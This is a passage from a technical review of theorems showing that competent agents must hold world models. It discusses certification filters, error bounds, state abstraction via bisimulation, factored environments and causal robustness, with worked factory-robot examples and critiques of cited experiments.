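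Like the original procedure, the filter checks only first actions, so a robot that chose the better alternative every time but never followed through would pass. A certificate is therefore evidence that the agent has a good estimate of how often a step succeeds, but not that it can carry out the step.

### Wrong models that fit the behaviour

Lu and colleagues use their Theorem 3.3, which concerns agents that perform badly, to explain why we shouldn't infer everything from the agent's behaviour. A model *rationalises* such an agent if the same behaviour would count as good performance in an environment that worked as the model describes. For example, a model in which repairs succeed half the time rationalises the second robot above, but it is wrong by 0.2.

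Suppose the agent's failure rate is above γ on every goal in some set, but at most δ according to the model, with δ smaller than γ. The theorem puts a lower limit on how wrong the model must be. If half the row error is at most Δ in every row, then the model can misstate the chance of success over n steps by at most nΔ. Small errors can't make a bad performance look good, so in at least one row

$$\Delta\;>\;\frac{(\gamma-\delta)\,P^*}{(2-\delta)\,n},$$

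where P* is the best possible chance of success. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, P* = 0.8 and ten steps, this is about 0.017. The theorem as stated gives the same limit for a single entry of a specially constructed model. For rationalising models in general, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the error can be spread over all |S| possible next states, so the guaranteed error in any one entry becomes negligible in a large environment.

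The proof has two gaps. It assumes that a rationalising model exists, but if the goal is to choose "repair" now and the robot waits, the robot fails in every model. The proof also treats a goal of depth n as if it took n steps, but an "eventually" sub-goal can take any number, and the certification questions contain many such sub-goals.

The more modest point behind the theorem, that behaviour alone doesn't show why an agent chose badly, still holds. A robot that calls the engineer when it should have repaired the machine may have underestimated its chances, or it may have estimated them correctly and planned badly. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about the agent's model outside the certified transitions.

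### Is the new bound tighter?

For 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, Lu and colleagues contrast 0.67% for their own bound with 5.31% for the older one. But 0.67% is the new bound itself, while 5.31% is the gap between the older bound and the actual error. The corresponding gap for the new bound is 0.35%.

The 5.31% gap is also too high. With 100 attempts, the older bound can't exceed 5.03% for any p, so the gap can't either. The comparison probably used the number of attempts in a formula that requires the goal depth, which is about twice as large.

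The comparison also leaves out the second, approximate bound that Richens and colleagues derived for small failure rates. The table, which uses p = 0.5, includes this bound and counts attempts the same way throughout.

| Failure rate (δ) | Attempts | New bound | Older general bound | Older bound for small δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
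| 0.1 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.004 |

The new bound is much tighter for nearly optimal agents and moderate numbers of attempts, the case Lu and colleagues emphasise. But its second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so at δ = 0.1 the older general bound is tighter beyond about 240 attempts, or beyond n = 530 if both formulas use the same n. Lu and colleagues' own results show a similar reversal at δ = 0.15, where the older bound has the smaller gap from 300 attempts onwards.

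The second term reflects a real weakness of the questions. With 1,000 attempts, exactly 510 successes are nearly as likely as exactly 509, so a robot loses little by confusing them. At δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the robot can behave as if p were 0.526, no matter how many attempts the goal includes.

For the same reason, a given δ doesn't describe the same agent in both theorems. Suppose repairs succeed 50% of the time and a robot's only mistake is to estimate 51%. With 1,000 attempts, its failure rate is about 4% on the exact-count goals and 62% on the "at most k" goals. The new bound gives an error limit of 0.011 for the first rate, and the older general bound gives 0.026 for the second. As the number of attempts grows, the first rate stays near 4% while the second approaches 100%. The exact-count goals are therefore better suited to an agent whose estimate is slightly wrong and stays that way,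 as a real agent's would be.

### What the filter selected in the experiments

The main experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on 4,000 random steps each, and the agents planned using the transition frequencies they had observed. The filter tested 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. As expected, certified estimates had lower errors than unfiltered ones, and stricter settings lowered the errors further.

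Stricter settings also left fewer certified transitions. The last column of the table is a calculation that is not in the paper. It shows how many of the agents' estimates would pass by luck if p were 0.2, assuming the agents tried each state-action pair about 40 times.

| Failure rate allowed (δ) | Attempts | Share certified | Share expected from sampling luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 26.0% | 26% |
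| 0.01 | 100 | 7.3% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 3.2% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 46.0% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 29.2% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 24.7% | 23% |

The match is close, so the filter seems to have picked out transitions whose observed frequencies happened to be near the true probabilities, not transitions the agents had learned better because they mattered more. More attempts only narrowed the range an estimate had to fall within.

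Results from a second, Atari-based environment with 100 states are harder to interpret. At δ = 0.01, the mean error of certified transitions rose from 2.8% with 10 attempts to 5.3% with 100, where the theorem's upper bound is 0.8%. Lu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but say these results support their main qualitative claims.

They also tested whether certificates predict success at longer tasks, in a 625-cell maze with an agent trained on 30,000 random steps. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door, but on the way to the pen and paper it kept walking into walls and got stuck in loops.

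The certificates would predict this behaviour, but this is a single comparison, and Lu and colleagues chose the locations after running the filter. The agent had on average about ten steps of experience per cell-action pair, and a random walk spreads its visits unevenly, so a simple count of the agent's visits to each area might have predicted the same result.

### What a web or coding agent would need

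Suppose a firm wants to certify that its web agent knows how often a log-in succeeds. The goals involve repeated attempts from the same state, which is feasible on a copy of the site with test accounts. Repeating a real purchase or a message to a customer is much less feasible. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes that agents learn from a model of the environment, partly because real actions can be costly, and lists computer use and machine learning engineering among the domains where this could help.

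If the agent can't be sure of returning, the goals are no longer transition-specific, because the chances of returning also affect which alternative is better. The filter could then reject an agent that knows p exactly, as it would in the refund example.

The firm also needs to know the true success rate. It could estimate the rate to within about three percentage points from logs of 1,000 log-ins, provided the site hasn't changed since. For rarer steps, there may be no logs or simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) notes that there is still no general-purpose world model for the language environments in which such agents work, and sets out to train one. If a trained simulator supplied the success rate, a certificate would show only that the agent agreed with the simulator, and both could be wrong.

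Someone has to choose the steps, because the filter only tests the transitions it receives. Lu and colleagues mention choosing the right item and entering the correct page as typical critical steps. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, approach the choice through *affordances*, the combinations of state and action in which an action is likely to have its intended result. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. They also prove a related necessity result, that an agent that achieves a set of intentions expressed in language must have a partial world model.

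In one test by Khetarpal and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had to stack three blocks. It planned with a perfect model of the environment but still failed badly when they gave it the wrong affordances and a limited search budget. A web agent could likewise have accurate estimates for every certified step and fail because the list left out a step it needed.

Once the firm has its list, the amount of testing depends on the length of the list and not on |S|. Twenty steps with 100 attempts each take 2,000 questions, plus the trials needed to measure twenty success rates. But if a plan requires all twenty steps to succeed, the error in its predicted chance of success can be as large as the sum of the individual errors. At p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound on this error is about 0.15. At δ = 0.1 it is about 0.75, which is of little use.

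The theorem also assumes a deterministic policy, while language agents often choose their words at random. Lu and colleagues leave this case to future work, along with certificates that don't require the true probability. Even on a test site, the firm can count two log-ins as repetitions of one transition only if their differences, such as the time or the advertisements on the page, don't affect whether the log-in succeeds.

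## Grouping states that behave alike

Two log-ins at different times of day are different states, but if the time has no effect on whether they succeed, an agent loses nothing by treating them as the same. A *state abstraction* is a rule that assigns every state to a group. If there are few enough groups, a theorem about small environments might apply to a very large one, but only if the states in each group behave alike.

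### Six states in three groups

A *bisimulation* groups states so that members of a group have the same relevant properties and, for every action, the same total probability of moving to each group. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to *lumpability*, a condition from 1960 under which a Markov process is still Markovian after we merge some of its states. In most of the literature, the relevant property is the immediate reward. The environments in the necessity theorems have no rewards, so here the relevant properties are those the goals refer to.

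Suppose the factory's machine can be in six states. It can be working and clean, working and dusty, or stopped because of a loose belt, a loose cable, a burnt motor or a cracked shaft. The table shows what happens if the robot chooses "repair" in each state.

| Present state | Working | Small fault (belt + cable) | Large fault (motor + shaft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, clean | 0.8 | 0.08 + 0.02 | 0.05 + 0.05 |
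| Working, dusty | 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 + 0 |
| Loose belt | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0 | 0 |
| Loose cable | 0.9 | 0 + 0.1 | 0 |
| Burnt motor | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 + 0 |
| Cracked shaft | 0.3 | 0 | 0 + 0.7 |

If the robot waits instead, a broken machine stays as it is, and a working one has the same probabilities as in the table. A clean machine is eight times as likely as a dusty one to lose its belt, but both have a 0.1 chance of a small fault. If the goals depend only on whether the machine works, the six states therefore form three groups: working, small fault and large fault. With two actions, the table of transition probabilities shrinks from 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 entries to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18.

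### Finding the groups

*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds these groups by *partition refinement*. It first separates states by the distinctions that matter, such as goal versus non-goal, then keeps splitting the groups until all states in each group behave alike.

In the example, the algorithm starts with two groups, working and broken. The two working states both have a 0.2 chance of breaking, so they stay together. Repairs succeed 90% of the time for two of the broken states and 30% for the other two, so the algorithm splits them into small and large faults. It then checks the working states again, since there are now two kinds of fault. Both working states have a 0.1 chance of each kind, so the algorithm stops.

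Dean and Givan prove that every set of initial distinctions leads to exactly one coarsest grouping of this kind. The number of splits grows in proportion to the number of final groups, and the number of checks grows with the square of that number. If the algorithm has to list every state, it needs on the order of |A||S|³ operations (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, 2012; first presented in 2004). For the world of three-token strings with ten actions, that is about 10^46 operations.

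Dean and Givan avoid listing every state by describing groups of states, such as "every state in which the machine is broken". However, they show that finding the simplest descriptions is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Splitting groups more than necessary is safe but leaves a larger model.

### Groups whose members differ slightly

Under exact bisimulation, even a tiny difference in transition probabilities can put two states in separate groups. If repairs succeeded 30% of the time for a burnt motor and 30.1% for a cracked shaft, the two faults would need separate groups. In *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, Dean, Givan and Leach (1997) allow members of a group to differ by up to ε. The smaller model then has a range for each transition probability instead of a single number.

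Ferns and colleagues measure how different two states are. With the weights they use in their experiments, their *bisimulation metric* is

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big[(1-\beta)\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\beta\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big],$$

where r is the immediate reward, between 0 and 1, and β discounts later rewards as in the simulation lemma. W_d is the lowest cost of turning one distribution over next states into the other, if moving probability between two states costs the distance between them. The definition refers to itself, so the calculation starts with all distances at zero and repeats until they settle. Two states have a distance of zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

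Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s. Ferns and colleagues prove that

$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le\frac{d(s,s')}{1-\beta}.$$

If a group C contains only states within ε of some central state, then its value in the smaller model satisfies

$$|V(C)-V(s)|\le\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

The second bound can be very loose. Suppose the robot always attempts a repair, repairs succeed 30% of the time for one fault and 40% for another, and a repaired machine earns a reward of 1 per step forever. With β = 0.9, the distance between the two faults is 0.053. The first bound on their difference in value is 0.53, which equals the actual difference. For a group with a radius of 0.053, the second bound is 10.6, even though no policy can earn more than 10.

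In a test on a grid of 25 cells, Ferns and colleagues got much tighter bounds by using the actual distances within each group. A simpler metric they tried was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but when distant rewards counted heavily, raising ε caused an abrupt change from merging no states to merging all of them.

### What a grouping can preserve

All these value bounds concern one particular reward. If the agent has only one reward to maximise, it may be able to use much coarser groups. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman set out five kinds of grouping, from finest to coarsest, and they restate them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*.

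| What members of a group share | Does planning with the groups give an optimal policy? | Are group-to-group probabilities always the same for all members? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of moving to each group (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | No |
| The value of every action if the agent then acts optimally | Yes | No |
| The best action and its value | Yes | No |
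| The best action only | Not always | No |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid world whose states also include a colour and a counter. If each has 1,000 possible values, together they multiply the number of states by a million. A grouping that preserves the values of all actions must keep the colour but can drop the counter, while one that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. The coarsest grouping also drops one of the two position coordinates, and planning with it gives a worse policy.

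A necessity theorem covers many goals and recovers transition probabilities, so it needs the first kind of grouping. With the other kinds, the chance of moving to a given group can depend on which state within the current group the agent is in, so there may be no single probability to recover.

### The recovery theorem on groups

Richens and colleagues don't apply their theorem to groups of states, but their definition of a goal allows this because a target can be any set of states. The extension below is derived from their proof.

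Suppose the groups form an exact bisimulation and the goals refer only to groups and actions. An outsider can then ask about ten attempts to repair *any* small fault. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 whether the belt or the cable is loose, so knowing which is loose doesn't help the robot. Its best chance of achieving the goal is the same as in an environment where the groups are the states. The original proof therefore applies, with the same error bound, to the probability that an action leads from one group to another.

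The number of groups, G, replaces |S| in every quantity that depended on |S|. With 1,000 groups and ten actions, the table has ten million entries, whether there are a million states or 10^5000. If the result of every action is certain, about 100,000 bits are enough to describe how the groups follow one another. The agent's memory also has to hold a rule for recognising a text's group, and that rule may take far more space than the table.

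Only the groups now have to be finite in number and communicating. The states can be infinite in number and need never recur. A full token history never recurs, but a mail agent can return to the group "one request open, nothing promised" whenever a similar request arrives.

Grouping doesn't make irreversible changes reversible, though. If a customer accepts only one offer in her life, she might accept a future offer before that point but never after it. Histories from before and after her acceptance must therefore be in different groups, and the agent can't get from the second group back to the first.

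### When members of a group differ

Members of a group will rarely have exactly the same probabilities. Suppose the chance that some action leads from group C to group D is between p₁ and p₂, depending on the member of C, and that p₂ − p₁ is at most ε. The agent may be able to steer towards members that suit its goal, favouring those with a low chance of success for the alternative "at most k successes" and those with a high chance for "more than k".

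*Stochastic dominance* limits how much this can help. Let X be the number of successes in m attempts, and let X₁ and X₂ be the binomial numbers of successes if every attempt had probability p₁ or p₂. Whatever the agent does, each attempt has a chance between p₁ and p₂, so for every k

$$P(X_1>k)\;\le\;P(X>k)\;\le\;P(X_2>k).$$

Suppose the agent switches to "at most k" at k*. Its best chance on this alternative is no more than P(X₁ ≤ k*), and its best chance on the other is at least P(X₁ > k*). Its failure rate therefore guarantees that

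$$P(X_1\le k^*)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,P(X_1>k^*).$$

This is the same condition as in the original proof, with p₁ in place of p, so k* can't be far below mp₁. The agent's choice at k* − 1 shows in the same way that k* can't be far above mp₂. For every member of the group, with its own probability p, the estimate k*/m therefore satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\epsilon+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

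The difference between members adds at most ε to the error, provided the agent can always return to the group.

Deeper goals don't remove this extra error. Suppose repairs succeed 30% of the time on a hot machine and 40% on a cool one, and the robot can choose when to try. With 1,000 attempts, an optimal robot switches near 0.35, but with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate can be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.38, because both alternatives are easy to achieve for values of k in between. More attempts widen this range towards 0.3 to 0.4.

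An approximate table can also mislead someone who uses it to plan. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that grouping states and actions can turn a fully observed environment into a partially observed one. A planner who sees only the groups doesn't know which state in a group is the actual one, and what happens next depends on that state. If this changes the probabilities by 0.01 at each step, the prediction error can add up to 1 over 100 steps.

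### Rich goals need fine groups

We can merge two states only if no goal distinguishes them, either directly or through the states that may follow. Suppose the factory's manager adds a goal that mentions a loose belt. The belt and cable faults now need separate groups. So do the clean and dusty machines, because their chances of developing a loose belt are 0.08 and 0.01. The motor and shaft faults can stay together if repairing either one always leaves the machine clean. The new goal therefore increases the number of groups from three to five.

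The number can grow very quickly. If goals refer to N independent yes-or-no properties, there may be 2^N groups. Twenty properties give about a million groups, and fifty give about 10^15, as many as there are strings of three tokens. (Treating the properties as separate variables can make such a number manageable.)

*From Tokens to States* (2026) describes a language model as an environment in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. If goals depend only on the last token, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 groups of states, however long the texts are. If goals depend on the last three tokens, there are 10^15 groups. If any complete string can be a goal, every text needs its own group.

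The guarantee can therefore be independent of the number of states only if we restrict the goals. This may be reasonable, since few people care about the exact wording of a customer's reply. As Zhu points out, a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. But the guarantee then applies to an agent competent at those goals, and its model may leave out everything else.

A more general agent has an advantage here. If it meets the performance condition on a very wide range of goals, it does so for many groupings at once, and an outsider can choose one afterwards. The outsider might use one grouping to see how often customers accept offers, and another to see how often they threaten to sue. Each grouping is small, even if a single grouping that captured both and everything else the agent can do would be enormous.

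Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proves a related result for finite environments that an agent sees only in part. Nixon takes a family of simple agents, limited in memory and time, and merges two histories if no agent in the family could observe a difference in what follows. Each family has a single smallest grouping, and adding agents to the family can only split the groups further.

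Nixon shows that if merged histories differ by at most ε, the error in a policy's total reward over T steps is at most LTε, where L measures how strongly rewards depend on observable differences. This bound can be useless when rewards depend on something hidden. Nixon calls it vacuous in a standard problem where the agent must guess which of two doors has a tiger behind it.

### Who chooses the groups

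The partition refinement algorithm needs the transition probabilities that the recovery procedure is supposed to find. In a presentation on abstraction, Jong and Stone say that groupings traditionally come from a person's prior knowledge or from computation on a given model. They add that discovering such structure automatically is harder than learning a policy.

An outsider could propose a grouping and test it on a sample. If they draw 300 random pairs of states, each pair from a single group, and the two states in every pair behave alike, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs differ. But comparing two states through the agent's choices requires goals that refer to each state individually, and an agent that is competent only at goals about groups might fail at those.

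Language models can also generate abstractions, as in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025). In the framework behind that work, an abstraction is *sound* only if, whenever the abstract model implies that a sequence of actions achieves a result, some detailed version of the sequence achieves it in the full model. Soundness would guarantee that a plan such as "find the invoice, then send it" can work, but it doesn't give the probability that each step succeeds.

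### What learned groupings guarantee

Neural networks can learn a grouping from experience, usually by compressing each state into a summary, a short list of numbers. One approach is to train the network to predict the next summary from the current summary and the action. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this *self-prediction* can recover a bisimulation without computing distances. If a summary is enough to predict the next summary, then states with the same summary must have the same chances of moving to each group. The network must also predict the relevant properties, because otherwise it could put every state in one group and predict perfectly.

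DeepMDP, which Gelada and colleagues published in 2019, trains a network to predict the next compressed state and the reward. If the prediction errors are small for every state and action, the compressed model gives nearly correct values for policies whose values change gradually between similar compressed states. Deep bisimulation, developed by Zhang and colleagues, instead trains the network so that distances between compressed states match bisimulation distances, and its guarantee depends on how closely they match. Both methods learn from the states in their training data, so low training error is weak evidence of accuracy on states the data rarely include.

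*Value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a weaker requirement. Choose a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same expected reward and the same expected value at the next step, for every policy and function in these sets. If the rewards are correct and the policies include every action, this means

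$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Suppose every function assigns the same value to a loose belt and a loose cable in the factory. A model that swaps their probabilities, 0.08 and 0.02, is then value equivalent even though two of its entries are wrong.

Each function adds one equation per row, and the probabilities in a row must also add up to 1, so it takes |S| − 1 independent functions to determine every row. That is five functions for the six-state machine and almost 10^15 for three-token strings. Value equivalence therefore involves the same trade-off as grouping. With few functions, a model can be small and wrong about most details, and adding enough functions rules out every table except the true one.

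### Abstractions for language agents

Language agents usually receive their full history at every step. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that extracts short facts from its experience and uses them and the current observation as its state. The paper presents learning new facts as refining the groups of states towards an approximate bisimulation. How close the plans are to optimal depends on how much the merged states still differ.

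*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaces the agent's history with a summary that a short Python program updates after each observation. Language models proposed, combined and repaired the programs, while the agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) stayed fixed. A program qualified if the agent kept at least 90% of the success rate it had with the full history in training and read less text than with a simple starting program.

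They learned a separate program for each of ten task families, six in a simulated household and four in simulated science experiments. The table gives results on new instances for six of the ten.

| Task family | Success with full history | Success with summary | Tokens per step, full history | Tokens per step, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household: pick and place | 1.00 | 0.96 | 281 | 82 |
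| Household: cool and place | 0.76 | 0.74 | 561 | 167 |
| Household: two objects | 0.90 | 0.86 | 430 | 402 |
| Science: lifespan | 1.00 | 0.92 | 260 | 136 |
| Science: classification | 0.50 | 0.44 | 395 | 169 |
| Science: forces | 0.42 | 0.75 | 394 | 412 |

Over three runs of all ten families, the agent succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often with the summaries (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). Differences within one family can be noise. The lifespan and forces tests had only 12 instances each, and with the full history alone, the success rate on forces ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 across runs.

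For "pick and place", the program records the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is holding and the phase of the task. Much of this information is necessary. When Chittepu and colleagues hid groups of such fields from the agent, success fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 points. For "two objects" and "forces", the search found little more than a record of recent events, which explains the small savings.

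These summaries preserve one agent's success at one family of tasks. Chittepu and colleagues explicitly don't require them to preserve the environment's transition probabilities. Two histories with the same summary may lead to quite different futures, as long as the agent still succeeds often enough, so the recovery theorem doesn't apply to these summaries.

A short summary can also allow very many groups. In principle, an 82-token summary drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^410 possible values. A program that fills in fixed fields has far fewer possible summaries, but even ten fields with ten possible values each would allow ten billion groups.

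## Environments made of separate variables

An agent with ten billion possible summaries doesn't need ten billion separate facts if each field in the summary follows its own simple rule. In a *factored environment*, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on the action and the current values of only a few variables, called its *parents*.

*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a production line where only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it within one time step. Suppose 30 machines stand around a circular conveyor belt, and each is either working or broken. At every step, a controller decides which machines to repair. A machine's chance of working at the next step depends on whether the controller repairs it, its own current condition, and the condition of its two neighbours, because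 jams can spread. Each machine therefore has three parents, including itself.

The factory has 2^30 states, or about 10^9. For any one action (a decision about all 30 machines), the full table of transition probabilities has 2^60 entries, or about 10^18. But each machine needs only one probability for each of the 2^3 = 8 settings of its parents, which makes 240 numbers. Across all possible actions there are only 480, since all that matters for a machine is whether the controller repairs it. Multiplying the machines' probabilities gives any entry of the full table:

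$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i P_i\big(s'_i\mid \text{parents}_i(s),\,a\big).$$

This formula assumes that the machines' next conditions are independent given the current state and the action. A power cut that stops all the machines at once would violate this assumption, unless the power supply is also a variable and the machines stop one step after it fails.

Grouping equivalent states would not achieve the same reduction if goals can involve every machine. A trillion-parameter network may be too small to store an arbitrary table of this size, but it can easily store 480 numbers.

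### How the errors combine

Osband and Van Roy prove that the row error of the whole environment is at most the sum of the row errors of its variables:

$$\|P-\hat P\|_1\;\le\;\sum_i\|P_i-\hat P_i\|_1.$$

The proof replaces the true probabilities with the estimated ones, one variable at a time. Each replacement adds at most that variable's own row error, which for a variable with two values is twice the error in its probability. If all 30 probabilities are off by 0.01, the row error for all the variables together is at most 30 × 0.02 = 0.6.

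Combined with the entry bound of Richens and colleagues, this sum implies that a row error of 0.1 takes a goal depth of about 200,000 at a failure rate of 0.1. A short calculation that is not in either paper gives a better result. It uses relative entropy, a measure of the difference between two distributions that adds up exactly over independent variables. For N variables with two values each,

$$\text{row error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{4N}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

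The required depth is then about 13,300. It would be about 240 billion if the outsider instead asked about one whole state at a time and all 10^9 next states were equally likely.

A depth of 13,300 is still demanding, because to keep the failure rate at 0.1, the agent could make only about one fatal error per 126,000 sub-goals. Goals about arbitrary sets of states would need a depth of only 890, but the agent would have to be competent at far more goals.

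### Recovering one variable at a time

Richens and colleagues don't apply their theorem to factored environments, but it can be extended to them in a similar way to groups of states. Suppose the outsider wants to know how often repairs to machine 7 succeed when it is broken and both its neighbours are working. An attempt now counts whenever these three machines are in this condition and the controller repairs machine 7, and it succeeds if machine 7 works at the next step. The other 27 machines can be in any condition, because they don't affect the probability. The number of successes in m attempts is therefore binomial, and the original error bound applies.

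The controller only has to return to this setting of three machines, not to a whole state. If each machine is independently working half the time, a given state occurs about once in a billion steps, while a given setting of three machines occurs about once in eight steps.

Some variables may never return to an earlier value. A mail agent's count of sent messages only grows, so no state that includes the count can recur. The outsider can still ask how often refund requests succeed if the count isn't a parent of the result. The method fails only if a parent changes permanently, as with a customer who only ever accepts one offer.

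The agent must be competent at goals about small sets of variables, such as "repair machine 7 while its neighbours are working, and succeed at most 20 times in 50 attempts". At a depth of 13,300, a binary search takes 13 questions to estimate each probability, or about 3,100 questions for the 240 probabilities that describe one action.

The outsider also has to know which variables are the parents. Suppose repairs succeed 90% of the time if the right-hand neighbour is working and 60% if it is jammed, but the outsider leaves this neighbour out. The estimate can then fall anywhere between 60% and 90%, as it can when states that behave differently are grouped together. Including an unnecessary variable is safer, but it doubles the number of settings.

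If the outsider knows only that each machine has at most three parents, the outsider can still identify those parents from the agent's choices. The outsider can estimate each machine's probabilities for every setting of every group of six variables, then look for three variables that make all the others irrelevant. Groups of six are large enough to compare any three candidates with the three true parents. For 30 machines this means about a billion probabilities per action, far more than 240 but far fewer than 10^18. Since the estimates are approximate, the outsider could miss a parent with a weak influence.

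### Learning the rules from experience

The same reduction helps an agent learn. Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, describe an agent that knows each variable's parents but not the probabilities. It keeps a count for each entry in the variables' small tables. One step in the factory updates the counts for all 30 machines. When the agent reaches a state where some entry is unfamiliar, it tries the relevant action. Otherwise, it either follows a nearly optimal policy or plans a route to a state with an unfamiliar entry.

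They prove that this agent becomes nearly optimal within a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of small-table entries. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the power is high. For the factory, suppose the agent plans ten steps ahead, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.1 in the average reward is acceptable. If we set the unstated constants in their analysis to 1, the agent needs about 10^19 observations of each entry. The additive error bound of Osband and Van Roy reduces this to around ten million.

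Osband and Van Roy measure the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. They study two methods, one of which repeatedly draws an environment at random from those that are plausible given the agent's experience, and then follows the best policy for that environment for one episode. In a symmetric case with N variables, K values per variable, J settings of the parents and actions that affect each variable, episodes of τ steps and T steps in total, its expected loss is at most

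$$15N\tau\sqrt{JKT\log(2NJT)}.$$

For the factory with ten-step episodes, this formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 2.3 trillion steps. That would be slow even in a simulator. But without the factored structure, any method needs on the order of |S||A| steps in the worst case, or about 10^18 here.

Both results assume that the agent knows the parents from the start. *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl et al., 2007) removes this assumption and proves that an agent can also learn the structure efficiently, even in one long run without resets.

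### A small model can be hard to use

Kearns and Koller treat planning as a "black box" that takes a single step of computation, and Osband and Van Roy also assume that a planner is available. They acknowledge that finding the best policy for a factored environment can take exponentially long. With 300 machines, the model needs only 2,400 numbers per action, but a planner that lists the states must handle about 2 × 10^90 of them.

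An agent could therefore know all the rules and still fail at some goals because it can't work out what to do in time. It would then not meet the necessity theorem's premise, despite having a perfect model. This is less of a problem for the either-or goals in the proof, because the controller can compare their alternatives using a single probability and can wait for the right setting of three machines without planning for the other 27.

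*Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) avoids the need for a separate planner by requiring each state's value to be a weighted sum of known terms that depend on the variables in a suitably local way. This requirement is plausible if each working machine earns money separately, but less so if the factory earns money only when all 30 machines work at once, because that reward can't be split into contributions from small groups of machines.

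### Agents that adapt to changed environments

The necessity theorem for variables linked by cause and effect is older than the one for transition probabilities. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to perform well after its environment changes.

The environment is a *causal Bayesian network*, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability table for each variable given its direct causes. The network also predicts what happens if someone intervenes on a variable. An agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the variables.

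Suppose a robot must decide every morning whether to call an engineer, before it can inspect the machine. It scores 1 for calling when the machine is faulty or not calling when the machine is fine, and 0 otherwise. Overnight power dips cause some of the faults, and the chance of a fault after a dip is 0.3. The outsider knows the scoring rule and wants to find this chance.

The outsider tells the robot about a *mixed intervention*, in which someone forces a power dip with probability q and otherwise breaks the machine. The chance of a fault is 0.3q + (1 − q). An optimal robot calls the engineer as long as this chance is above one half, so it stops calling when q exceeds about 0.714. The outsider can use that value of q to calculate the unknown probability as 1 − 1/(2q) = 0.3.

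If the same procedure gives a fault probability of 0.1 for nights when someone prevents dips, the outsider also learns that dips influence faults. If faults occur on 14% of ordinary nights, dips must occur on 20% of those nights, since 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. The general proof works back from the utility in this way until it has covered all the causes.

For almost all environments of this kind, optimal decisions under all mixed interventions determine the whole causal network among the variables that influence the utility, directly or through what the agent observes. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a cause changes how much a variable fluctuates without affecting the average utility.

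Agents that aren't optimal must still have an approximate network. Here δ is the largest absolute shortfall in expected utility under any of the interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the example, a robot with δ = 0.1 can switch early or late enough to give an estimate from 0.22 to 0.36. With δ = 0.01, the range is 0.293 to 0.307.

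Errors can grow when the outsider works back from an effect to a weak cause. To find the frequency of dips, the outsider divides by 0.2, the difference a dip makes to the chance of a fault, so an error of 0.01 in the overall fault rate becomes an error of 0.05 in the frequency of dips. Richens and Everitt note that an imperfect agent's decisions may not reveal some weak causal relations at all.

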